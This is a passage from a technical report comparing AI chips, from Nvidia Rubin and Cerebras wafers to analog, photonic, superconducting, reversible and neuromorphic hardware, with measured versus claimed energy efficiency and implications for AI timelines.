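| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 10 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 310 |
| Google TPU 8t (training) | April 2026 | 12.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 480 |
| Google TPU 8i (inference) | April 2026 | 10.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 290 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 35 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 460 |

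Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the B200 at 4-bit arithmetic but only 2.4 times as fast at reading memory, so memory is now a bigger bottleneck. The memory is also slower than planned. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* had given its speed as 22 terabytes a second. At 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only about 1.6 times as fast as the B200, according to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis.

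Google split its new generation of TPUs into two chips because training and inference need different balances of arithmetic and memory. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that both chips do up to twice as much work per watt as the previous TPU, and that the training chip does up to 2.7 times as much work per dollar and the inference chip up to 1.8 times as much.

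The gain on a whole task can be bigger than the gain in arithmetic. Nvidia says a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its Blackwell predecessor. That figure is for one model with long prompts and fast responses, and other work will gain less. But a startup that set out in 2024 to beat Blackwell tenfold on this kind of work would now have no advantage.

Nvidia's next speed gain may come more from adding silicon than from improving it. According to Wccftech's description of the company's 2025 plans, a GPU called Rubin Ultra would be twice as fast as Rubin because it would join four large pieces of silicon instead of two, with each piece no faster than before. AMD's *OCP 2026 Keynote Replay* estimates that its AI systems became four times as energy-efficient from 2024 to 2026, and sets a goal of 20 times by 2030, which would require gains of about 50%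 a year from 2026.

### Whole wafers and single-model chips

Some companies keep ordinary silicon but store the parameters next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Chipmakers normally cut a wafer, a disc of silicon, into dozens of chips. Cerebras makes one processor from nearly the whole wafer. The third version is 57 times the size of an Nvidia H100 (Willison, 2024) and keeps its data in fast memory on the wafer.

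The latest system, CS-4, went on sale in August 2026 with three wafers in each rack. Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026) lists a memory speed of 43.2 petabytes a second for each wafer, about 2,250 times Rubin's. Memory speed limits how fast a model can write for one user. A network with 100 billion four-bit parameters occupies 50 gigabytes, which a single Rubin GPU can read only 384 times a second. If the network uses every parameter for every token, it can't write more than 384 tokens a second for one user.

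| System | Model | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | Kimi K2.6 (a trillion parameters) | 981 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B (31 billion) | 3,400 |
| Groq | Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion) | About 600 |
| Cerebras | Llama 3.1 8B | About 2,000 |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | About 17,000 |

The first figure, from May 2026, was nearly seven times the speed of GPU-based services, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*. At that speed, each 50,000-token attempt in reinforcement learning would take 51 seconds instead of more than eight minutes.

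In exchange, Cerebras gives up memory capacity. Each wafer holds 44 gigabytes. At four bits each, the parameters of a trillion-parameter model take up 500 gigabytes, which would require 12 wafers but fit on two Rubin GPUs. The investment firm Activant Capital found that Cerebras was still the most expensive provider of one popular open model after offering it for about a year.

A wafer is also less impressive at raw arithmetic. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* explains that the advertised 250 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per wafer assumes that most multiplications are by zero and can be skipped. Without that assumption, the figure is 25 × 10<sup>15</sup>. At an estimated 120 to 140 kilowatts, the rack performs about 0.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> 16-bit operations per joule, little more than a third of Rubin's figure. For a large training run, where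 each parameter is used many times, GPUs look like the better purchase.

Cerebras (2026) says that its CS-4 system can exceed 1,000 tokens a second on models with more than ten trillion parameters, but it extrapolated this figure from internal tests. In *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026), the company aims for 5,000 tokens a second on the largest models with its next system in 2027. The system after that will stack memory on top of the wafer, because the wafer has no area left for more memory.

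Taalas, a startup founded in 2023, goes further and builds one model's parameters permanently into the circuits. Its first chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The table's figure of 17,000 tokens a second comes from Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI*. Anyone can try the chip through a public chatbot, but the company made the speed comparison itself.

Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* gives HC1's power as around 200 watts, which is also a company figure. That is 12 millijoules per token, a tenth of what *Any-Rate* estimates for a similar model that reads its parameters from separate memory. This is about the saving expected from removing most of the memory traffic.

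HC1 can't switch to another model, although users can add small sets of adjustable parameters. To fit the model on the chip, Taalas squeezed most parameters into three bits each. In *Taalas HC1*, a contractor for the company who writes the newsletter kaitchup says this "clearly impacts model quality". The chip is already about as large as a chip can be, and at the same density a trillion-parameter model would need 125 of them. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* reports that the second version is meant to hold about 20 billion parameters per chip.

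Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months. That may be quick enough for a company that serves the same model to millions of people for a year. Such a chip is no use for training, where the parameters change at every step. The startup Etched has compromised with a chip that can load any Transformer but can't run other kinds of network. Dally argues against narrow designs in general, because a new model such as DeepSeek V3 can process text in a way the chip's designers did not foresee.

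The large chipmakers are already adopting these ideas. Nvidia put Groq 3 LPX, an add-on rack for fast token generation, into full production in August 2026, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured it at 3,400 tokens a second. In the same month, AMD agreed to buy Taalas and said it would combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). Developers of new substrates will therefore have to beat specialized silicon as well as GPUs.

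### The physical limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Ordinary chips discard bits at nearly every step, so Landauer's limit applies to them.

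No practical chip will get close to it. A transistor that stored a bit with so little energy would keep losing it to random thermal motion, and reliable storage takes ten to 100 times as much. One multiplication also needs many transistors, and the chip has to charge the wires between them. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate a practical limit from both costs:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V<sup>2</sup>

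Q is the energy to switch a transistor, and N is the number of switches in one 4-bit operation, each of which charges one wire. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage.

They gave each quantity a range, such as 30 to 3,000 for N and 0.1 to 0.6 volts for V, and drew thousands of random combinations. With every quantity at the middle of its range, switching and wiring each take about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> joules. The average of the draws, on a logarithmic scale, was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule. At that efficiency, each operation would use about 74,000 times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

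This is 207 times the efficiency of the H100, after adjusting for its longer numbers. The uncertainty is large, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. The table converts the remaining room for improvement into years, starting from the H100's release in 2022 and assuming that efficiency keeps growing by 40% a year.

| Limit, compared with the H100 | Years to reach it | Date |
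|---|---|---|
| 41× (one standard deviation lower) | 11 | 2033 |
| 207× (central estimate) | 16 | 2038 |
| 1,040× (one standard deviation higher) | 21 | 2043 |

Progress could also slow well before the limit. If efficiency doubled only every 2.7 years, the average for computers since 2000, chips would reach the central estimate in 2043.

Rubin's figures suggest there is still plenty of room for improvement. Nvidia puts 40,000 of these GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts each. At full speed, each GPU would do 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> 4-bit operations per joule, about 340 times below the limit. The gap for the chip alone is smaller, because the 2.5 kilowatts also covers cooling, networking and other processors.

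Nvidia's researchers have already come closer on a tiny test chip. Dally reports 95.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule, within a factor of 50 of the limit. They did this by lowering the voltage, but at its lowest voltage the chip runs at less than a tenth of its top speed. A company wanting both efficiency and speed would have to buy far more silicon.

The limit is probably optimistic for real programs, because Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and left out memory access. But two-bit numbers could raise the limit about fourfold, allowing another four years of progress at the present rate. The limit doesn't apply to chips that compute with light, inside memory or without erasing bits.

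If human-level AI takes until around 2050, ordinary chips may stop improving a decade or more before then. In that case, a new kind of computing hardware could save much more than a year or two.

### Electricity and memory supply

AI companies could run short of chips or electricity long before chips reach a physical limit. TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* (2026) reports a shortage of memory. This gives an advantage to any company whose chips need less of it, and HC1 needs no high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

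Electricity is currently a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if the chip were free, the same money would buy only 11 times as much computing. Much larger gains would also require hardware that uses less electricity per computation.

The supply of electricity may matter more than its price. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. The agency expects AI-focused data centres to triple their use over the same period, or about 25% growth a year. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, these centres' total computing could grow only 1.75-fold a year, about half the recent rate.

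The leading companies may do better than that. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Companies can also run more chips on the power they have. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Nvidia told a chip conference in August 2026 that evening out sudden peaks in power use, along with other changes, could allow up to 40% more GPUs on the same power supply. That gain would equal about a year of progress in the chips themselves.

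If electricity did limit growth in computing to 1.75-fold a year while algorithms improved threefold a year, a tenfold improvement in energy efficiency would bring human-level AI forward by about 1.4 years, compared with about one year at the recent pace. A device that was ten times cheaper but used the same power would save almost no time, because companies would have no electricity to run more of them.

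## Can light, memory cells or superconductors run today's AI better?

Several companies and laboratories are building devices that would run existing neural networks without ordinary digital arithmetic. In theory, some of them would use a hundredth of a GPU's energy, or far less, but measured results are much more modest. The most complete processor that calculates with light uses about twice as much energy per operation as Nvidia's Rubin GPU.

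### Multiplying with memory cells

*Analog in-memory computing* gets around the memory wall by doing the arithmetic inside the memory that holds a network's parameters. It is analog because it represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage, instead of by a string of bits. People once used mechanical analog computers to predict the tides (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*).

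Each memory cell stores one parameter, or *weight*, as a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through the cell. The cells sit where the row and column wires of a grid cross. Here is a two-by-two grid, with conductances in microsiemens (µS).

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 3 µS | 2 µS |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 1 µS | 4 µS |

The voltages on the rows are the inputs. The current through a cell equals its voltage times its conductance, so each cell performs a multiplication. All the cells in a column feed the same wire, where their currents add up:

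column 1: (0.2 × 3) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.7 microamps

column 2: (0.2 × 2) + (0.1 × 4) = 0.8 microamps

The grid has done four multiplications and two additions in one step. With 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it would do a million multiplications in one step without moving any weights.

But analog circuits are more prone to error than digital ones. If the 3 µS cell has an actual conductance of 3.2 µS, column 1 gives 0.74 microamps instead of 0.7. Such a small deviation wouldn't change a digital circuit's result, because the circuit only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1.

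Conductances can also drift over time. If every cell in the grid lost 10%, the outputs would fall to 0.63 and 0.72, and the chip could scale them back up. But real cells drift by different amounts, so no single correction works for all of them. Drift is a particular problem in phase-change memory, which stores a weight in the arrangement of a material's atoms. In *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices*, Spoon, Tsai and colleagues (2021) studied how to run BERT, an early language model, on such memory. They added noise during training so that the network learned to tolerate it, and left part of the work to digital circuits.

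### Converting between analog and digital

The rest of the computer is digital, so a converter has to turn each input into a voltage and another has to turn each column's current back into a number. A grid with N rows and N columns does N<sup>2</sup> multiplications but needs only 2N conversions. The average energy is therefore

energy per multiplication = m + 2c/N

where m is the energy used in a cell and c is the energy of one conversion. In a 64-by-64 grid, 32 multiplications share the cost of each conversion, while in a 1,024-by-1,024 grid, 512 do. But engineers can't enlarge the grid indefinitely, because voltage falls along the wires and the most distant cells get a weaker signal.

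In a new chip from IBM and the memory maker Micron, the converters and their supporting circuits need about 5 square millimetres, 20 times the area of the memory cells. Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *3D-NAND-CIM*, bonded a silicon chip full of converters to flash memory, the kind that stores photos in a phone. They set each cell to one of 16 conductances. A converter reads a column of cells by repeatedly filling a small capacitor with the column's current and counting the fills.

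The chip stores about 25 million weights. Narayanan and colleagues loaded it with an image-recognition network of 11 million weights and ran every step except the matrix multiplications in ordinary software.

| Test | Accuracy in software | Accuracy with the analog chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting images into 10 categories | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Sorting images into 100 categories | 79.8% | 76.6% |

The circuits did 4.2 trillion operations per joule, with errors about as large as those from rounding the weights to three bits. IBM's 2023 phase-change chip did up to 20 trillion. Rubin does about 14 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, counting the energy used for cooling and networking.

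The comparison favours flash more when a model is writing for one user. The flash chip uses about 0.5 picojoules per weight, for one multiplication and one addition. A GPU uses about 14 picojoules just to read a 4-bit weight from high-bandwidth memory. The GPU catches up only when it serves around 40 users at once, because it then uses each weight 40 times per read. But ordinary silicon can achieve much of the same saving. By Taalas's own figures, its HC1 chip, which has the weights built into its circuits, uses about 1.5 picojoules per weight for the whole chip.

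The flash chip stores weights much more densely than its predecessors. At its density, a trillion-parameter model would cover about three wafers, compared with more than 200 at the density of IBM's 2023 chip. The tradeoff is that the chip can use only one of its 48 memory layers at a time.

The networks people have run on analog chips are tiny by current standards. The 2023 chip ran a speech-recognition network, and a 2022 flash chip with room for about 80 million weights detected people's poses. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a demonstration with ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT.

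These chips are also poorly suited to training, which changes the weights at every step. To load new weights, Narayanan and colleagues had to erase a whole block of flash memory and then set the cells one by one. *Material to system-level benchmarking of CMOS-integrated RRAM with ultra-fast switching* cites predictions that analog memory with cells that are quicker to rewrite could make training 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. Nobody has come close to showing this on a large network.

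### Where a 70,000-fold saving comes from

The most striking claim for analog hardware concerns *attention*, the part of a language model that uses earlier text. For every token, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To write a new token, it compares the latest token with all the stored keys to calculate how much each earlier token matters, then blends the values using those weights. A GPU has to fetch all these numbers from memory for each new token.

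In *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025) designed a circuit that would keep the keys and values in two analog grids. They chose *gain cells*, which hold a number as electric charge on a capacitor. Flash would be too slow and would wear out, because the model adds keys and values with every token. The charge in a gain cell leaks away in milliseconds in ordinary silicon, although cells made from other materials can hold it for seconds.

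The first grid compares the new token with the keys. Its output charges a circuit that emits a pulse whose length represents the result. The pulse goes straight into the second grid, which blends the values, so the design avoids the resource-intensive conversion between the two steps. Because larger grids would be less accurate, Leroux and colleagues used 16 pairs of 64-by-64 grids to cover 1,024 tokens.

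They calculate that this circuit would use 70,000 times less energy than an H100 and run 100 times as fast. Both figures come from circuit simulations, because nobody has built the chip.

The GPU also had very little work to do in this comparison. The preprint *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (2024) describes measuring two other GPUs as they generated one token at a time for twelve attention heads, small units that each compare tokens separately. If the H100 test was similar, the 70,000-fold saving implies that the H100 used about 5 millijoules per token. Reading all the keys and values from high-bandwidth memory should take only about 0.09 millijoules, so most of the GPU's energy seems to have gone to overheads that matter less when it has more work to do. The analog circuit would use about 1,200 times less energy than the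 memory reading alone.

A factor of 1,200 would still be enormous, but it would apply only to attention. If attention accounts for 30% of a model's energy use, eliminating that 30% would make the whole model only 1.4 times as efficient. Leroux and colleagues acknowledge that a large overall saving would require improving the other parts too. Even within their circuit, ordinary digital control and routing would use two-thirds of the energy.

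The simulated accuracy was good for such imprecise arithmetic. On a set of standard language tests, the team's adapted GPT-2 averaged 41.8%, compared with 43.0% for the original. A version with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 51.7%, compared with 55.1%. Leroux and colleagues attribute the larger gap mostly to less training, since a digital copy they trained from scratch scored 50.2%.

### Calculating with light

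Light can also multiply and add. Suppose a beam's brightness represents 0.8, and a device called a modulator lets half the light through. The beam that comes out has a brightness of 0.4, which is 0.8 × 0.5. If several such beams fall on one detector, it produces a current proportional to their total brightness. The beams can cross a grid of modulators in less than a billionth of a second.

In April 2025, *Nature* published papers on two large chips that work with light. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes PACE, a Lightelligence chip with a 64-by-64 grid. Each input is either light or dark. According to *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025), an electronic circuit compares each output with a threshold to produce a new pattern of light and dark,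 which goes through the grid again. This repeats until the pattern stops changing.

This procedure solves Ising problems, which involve choosing one of two states for each of many linked items. Dumé reports that PACE solves them 500 times as fast as the best GPU-based systems. But this is weak evidence about how well it would run a language model, because PACE's speed comes from repeating one small calculation with the same weights. In *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (2026), Lightelligence's own researchers present PACE as an accelerator for optimization problems and treat the other *Nature* chip, from the American company Lightmatter, as the general-purpose one for AI.

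In *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*, Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues ran several kinds of neural network on Lightmatter's processor. The processor has four 128-by-128 grids, about a million optical components and 50 billion transistors. It sorted images with the ResNet network, ran the language model BERT and played Atari games. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* also describes a small text generator that worked with a collection of Shakespeare's writing. On one image test, the processor reached 97.8% of the accuracy of a 32-bit digital computer, with no retraining of the network.

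Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* explains how the team made its analog circuits so accurate. As in Nvidia's 4-bit format, each block of numbers shares a scale, so small and large numbers can both use the circuits' full range. The processor also amplifies the analog signal before converting it to digital, which lets the converter detect smaller differences, but too much amplification pushes the largest values beyond the converter's range. Temperature also affects the components, so the processor has to stabilize each one continuously.

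The processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, roughly half Rubin's figure for 16-bit arithmetic. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in 2025 said it "still lags behind electronic solutions", though some of the results came very close.

The light itself accounts for only 2% of the power. The optics are also idle most of the time because the electronics are slower. Lightmatter says one pass through a grid takes 0.2 nanoseconds, but the total speed implies that each grid starts a new calculation only every 2 nanoseconds. Faster optics would therefore not improve this processor much unless the converters and control circuits improved too.

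### Why optical processors are hard to enlarge

Larger grids would spread the energy used for conversion over more multiplications. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites a study of Transformers on optical hardware, which found that light saves energy mainly with large models and large batches of work. But optical components measure micrometres to millimetres, far bigger than transistors, and each one loses some light. *All-optical temporal integration mediated by subwavelength heat antennas* describes grids larger than 64 by 64 as challenging for these reasons. Lightmatter has already built a grid twice that wide, and its team thinks 512 by 512 is possible on a single chip.

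Making the light brighter only partly solves the problem, because silicon distorts very bright light. Noise also builds up as a signal passes through one grid after another. *Temporally plastic photonic processor for real-time adaptive computing* estimates that its design could handle about 17 passes. A network with many more layers would have to convert its signals to digital form along the way, which uses energy.

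Attention causes a further difficulty, because both of the numbers being multiplied keep changing. Many optical chips can change their inputs quickly but not their weights. Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, get around this with a piece of algebra:

(a + b)<sup>2</sup> − (a − b)<sup>2</sup> = 4ab

Their device encodes a + b in one branch and a − b in another. Each branch responds to the square of its signal, and a pair of detectors subtracts one result from the other. If a is 3 and b is 2, the difference is 25 − 1 = 24, or four times the product of a and b. This also works for negative numbers, which brightness alone can't represent.

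Ning and colleagues used their chip for image processing, medical images and a Transformer that generates content. They project that a scaled-up version would do 9.5 trillion operations per joule with fixed weights and 4.6 trillion when both the weights and the inputs change. The chip they tested controls light by heating its components, so it accepts new numbers only 12,500 times a second, which is about 40,000 times slower than Lightmatter's processor. The projected efficiency depends on components that the test did not use.

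Estimates of energy efficiency tend to fall when researchers count more of the system. In *System-Level Performance Modeling of Photonic In-Memory Computing*, Arockiaraj, Wijeratne and colleagues (2026) included the time spent fetching data from memory and converting between light and electricity. Their design averaged 2.5 trillion operations per joule on three scientific problems. This figure comes from a model of the machine, and the design uses too few bits per number for a direct comparison with 16-bit arithmetic.

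Other working prototypes are much smaller. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was fitted into a standard server rack and connected to PyTorch, the software many AI researchers use, but its grid has only nine inputs and three outputs. *LightIN* reports a chip that multiplies 4-by-4 matrices using 1.9 picojoules for each multiplication and addition, about 13 times the energy Rubin uses with 4-bit numbers.

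Light can train a network at a very small scale. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate for inference* describes a device that learned to sort images of 112 by 112 pixels, updating its weights as it went. It performs 120 billion operations a second, so matching one H100 would take more than 8,000 such devices.

The move towards shorter numbers should help optical chips, because the energy they need rises very steeply with precision. But the GPUs they compete with have gained more from this move than from any other change.

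### Connecting chips with light

Light is much closer to wide use for carrying data than for calculating. Optical links only have to carry bits from one chip to another, not multiply accurately, and long electrical wires use a lot of energy to carry the same bits. *LightIN* notes that the industry already uses silicon-based optical components widely for data transmission. The newer idea is to run optical links right up to the processor.

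Lightmatter itself now concentrates on this. It presented the processor it described in *Nature* as a look ahead, and wrote that "the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips". *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes its connection system, Passage, as an early product that can carry 114 terabits a second. That is about 14 terabytes a second, nearly three-quarters of the speed at which a Rubin GPU reads its own memory. Ayar Labs, backed by Nvidia, AMD and Intel, is working on optical replacements for the electrical links at a chip's edge. Celestial AI wants to let processors use memory elsewhere almost as if it were their own.

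Optical links could speed up existing GPUs without any change to the neural networks. They would help most in very large training runs, where chips spend a lot of time exchanging results, and would do little for a job that fits on one chip. Lightmatter argues that moving data would still limit efficiency even if calculation used almost no energy, which is a good reason to expect more from its links than from its processor.

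### Superconducting circuits

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when they are very cold. A thin barrier between two pieces of superconductor forms a switch called a Josephson junction. A small current crosses the barrier without voltage. When the current exceeds a threshold, the junction emits a very short voltage pulse, and a circuit can treat a pulse as a 1 and its absence as a 0. Unlike analog grids, these circuits are digital and could in principle do the same arithmetic as a GPU.

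Each pulse takes very little energy, but the refrigerator takes a lot. Removing one joule of heat from a chip at 4 kelvin (−269°C) to a room at 300 kelvin requires at least

(300 − 4) / 4 = 74 joules

and real refrigerators need several times more. *A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* (2019) cites an estimate that superconducting devices could use 100 times less energy than CMOS even after cooling. If the refrigerator needed 400 joules for each joule it removed, the cold chip itself would have to use about 40,000 times less than its silicon rival.

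Memory is the bigger problem for AI. Superconducting circuits need more devices for each logic gate than CMOS does, and engineers have no dense memory made from Josephson junctions. *A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* therefore predicts that these circuits will suit jobs that do many calculations on very little data, such as bitcoin mining. Running a language model with a trillion parameters is nearly the opposite kind of job. Most of the weights would have to be stored in another kind of memory and moved to the cold circuits.

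Researchers hope to pack junctions more tightly, and *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (2024) cites work on reaching 400 million devices per square centimetre. The H100 already has about 25 times that many transistors in the same area. So far, the argument for superconducting AI depends on calculations about future machines rather than measurements from a chip running a modern network.

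### Chips that reuse their energy

An ordinary chip wastes energy partly because it changes voltages abruptly. It charges a wire to represent a 1, then discharges it to represent a 0, losing the stored energy as heat. An *adiabatic* circuit raises and lowers voltages gradually, so it can recover some of that energy. *Reversible* logic complements this by keeping enough information to run each calculation backwards. It never has to erase a bit, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply to it.

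The British startup Vaire tested a chip of this kind, called Ice River, in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it was the first chip to contain both reversible logic and a pendulum-like power supply. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, said Vaire was closer than anyone before it to a useful reversible chip.

Vaire had said a few months earlier that its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, according to Kahn (2025). The complete chip saved only about 30% compared with a traditional chip doing the same calculations, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. If these factors are the energy an ordinary circuit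 uses divided by the energy Ice River uses, the savings are 29% and 44%. The adder is the circuit that calculates, and its 29% saving equals about one year of normal progress in the efficiency of AI chips.

Ice River can't run a neural network. Co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the chip's logic consisted of simple, unoptimized circuits such as adders, because the team had put more effort into the power supply. The second chip is supposed to compete with ordinary chips on speed, power and size.

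Larger energy savings require slower chips. In an interview with FirstPrinciples, Earley explained that a chip running at half speed would use a quarter as much power, so two of them could do the work of one fast chip with half the electricity. But at the H100's price and power use, one fast chip would cost $33,000 over five years, including electricity. Two half-speed chips would cost nearly twice as much: $60,000 for the chips and $1,500 for electricity. Using slower chips makes sense only if chips become much cheaper or if a company can't get more electricity at any price.

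### Computers built from moving molecules

The most extreme proposal is a mechanical computer with parts a few atoms wide. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out a design in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. It uses knobbed rods that cross at right angles. The position of one rod determines whether its knob blocks another rod from sliding, just as the voltage on a transistor determines whether current can flow. An engineer could build any digital circuit by combining rods in this way.

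*Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives the size of one of Drexler's logic gates as about 16 cubic nanometres and projects 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per joule at around a gigahertz. That is about 700 times the number of 4-bit operations Rubin can do per joule, and an instruction usually does more than a 4-bit operation. A computer of one cubic millimetre would perform 10<sup>19</sup> instructions a second, but it would give off a kilowatt of heat, so nobody could simply stack many of them into a large block.

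In *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10\*\*-24 joules*, Merkle (1989) put the energy of one lock operation at about 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. He noted that a proposed reversible superconducting switch would need a thousandth of that energy at 4 kelvin, not counting the energy used for cooling.

These figures describe machines that nobody knows how to build. The design requires factories that can put each atom in its intended place, millions of times over, and no such factory exists. In the 1990s, scientists at IBM used a microscope's needle to slide single molecules along a groove like the beads of an abacus. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* presents this as an early mechanical device and describes Drexler's design as "not yet built". Forecasters therefore have no evidence for estimating when a molecular computer might arrive.

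### Claimed and measured gains

Some of the figures below cover a complete processor, and others cover only the part that does the arithmetic. For comparison, Rubin performs about 14 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, or 1.6 trillion 16-bit operations.

| Device | Claimed or projected | Measured | What the figures cover | Largest workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash memory cells (IBM and Micron) | Capacity for much larger models | 4.2 trillion operations per joule | Analog core only | Image network with 11 million weights |
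| Gain cells for attention | 70,000 times less energy than an H100, and 100 times the speed | Nothing (simulated) | Attention only | GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, simulated |
| Light (Lightmatter) | Efficiency comparable to electronic chips | 0.8 trillion 16-bit operations per joule | Whole processor, without its server | BERT, image recognition and a small text generator |
| Light (PACE) | 500 times as fast as GPU-based systems | The same, according to its makers | Ising problems only | Ising problems |
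| Light (Ning and colleagues' chip) | 4.6 to 9.5 trillion operations per joule | Accuracy only, at 12,500 inputs a second | Scaled-up design | Image tasks and a Transformer |
| Superconducting logic | 100 times less energy than CMOS | Nothing for AI | Logic and cooling, without large memory | Bitcoin-mining circuit, as a design |
| Reversible logic (Ice River) | Half the electricity | About 30% less energy | Test circuits and their power supply | Adders and other simple circuits |
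| Molecular rods | 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per joule | Nothing (not built) | Processor design | None |

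## Could machines that compute in a different way bring human-level AI sooner?

Some machines can't run today's neural networks well unless researchers redesign the networks to suit the hardware. These machines include chips modelled on the brain, circuits that compute with random noise, quantum computers and dishes of living neurons. The best-documented language model on any of them has 370 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as a trillion-parameter model.

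A machine that computes in a different way would bring human-level AI sooner only if the hardware worked and someone found good algorithms for it. If each had a 30% chance and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 9%.

### Chips that communicate in spikes

A *neuromorphic* chip imitates the brain's neurons, which signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Each artificial neuron keeps a running total of its input. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to the neurons it connects to and starts again from zero. If the threshold is 1 and three spikes arrive through connections with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the total rises to 0.4, then 0.7, then 1.2, and the neuron sends a spike after the third. The chip only has to add weights, not multiply them.

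A neuromorphic chip also works only when a spike arrives, which engineers call *event-driven* computing. If 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others and 5% of them fire, the chip reads 50,000 weights instead of a million. A GPU gains little from inactive neurons when they are scattered through the network. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPU's circuits work in lockstep and its memory is fastest at reading long unbroken blocks. Neuromorphic chips also store weights beside the neurons that use them, which avoids much of the memory wall.

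The largest machines of this kind have as many neurons as a small animal. Intel's Hala Point, built from 1,152 Loihi 2 research chips, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It uses at most 2,600 watts and is about the size of a microwave oven. China's Darwin Monkey has over two billion neurons and uses about 2,000 watts, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

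Intel says Hala Point can reach 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule (Data Center Dynamics' *Intel unveils 1.15bn neuron neuromorphic system Hala Point*). This figure is close to Rubin's 14 trillion 4-bit operations per joule.

The German company Sparxity sells racks of another chip, SpiNNaker2, which has 152 small processor cores. The company says it has built 70,000 chips and installed 12 racks for 30 customers (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*). For comparison, a single data centre can hold 40,000 far more powerful GPUs.

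### Language models on brain-like chips

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a language model on 24 Loihi 2 chips. They had to use an unusual design in which every weight in the main layers is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, so the chip can replace multiplications with additions. The model also keeps a fixed-size running summary of the earlier text instead of looking back at all of it, as a Transformer does.

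The table compares their results for writing one token at a time with those of other hardware, including Taalas's HC1, an ordinary silicon chip with one model built into its circuits.

| Hardware | Parameters | Tokens per second | Millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, estimated from one chip | 370 million | 71.3 | 59 |
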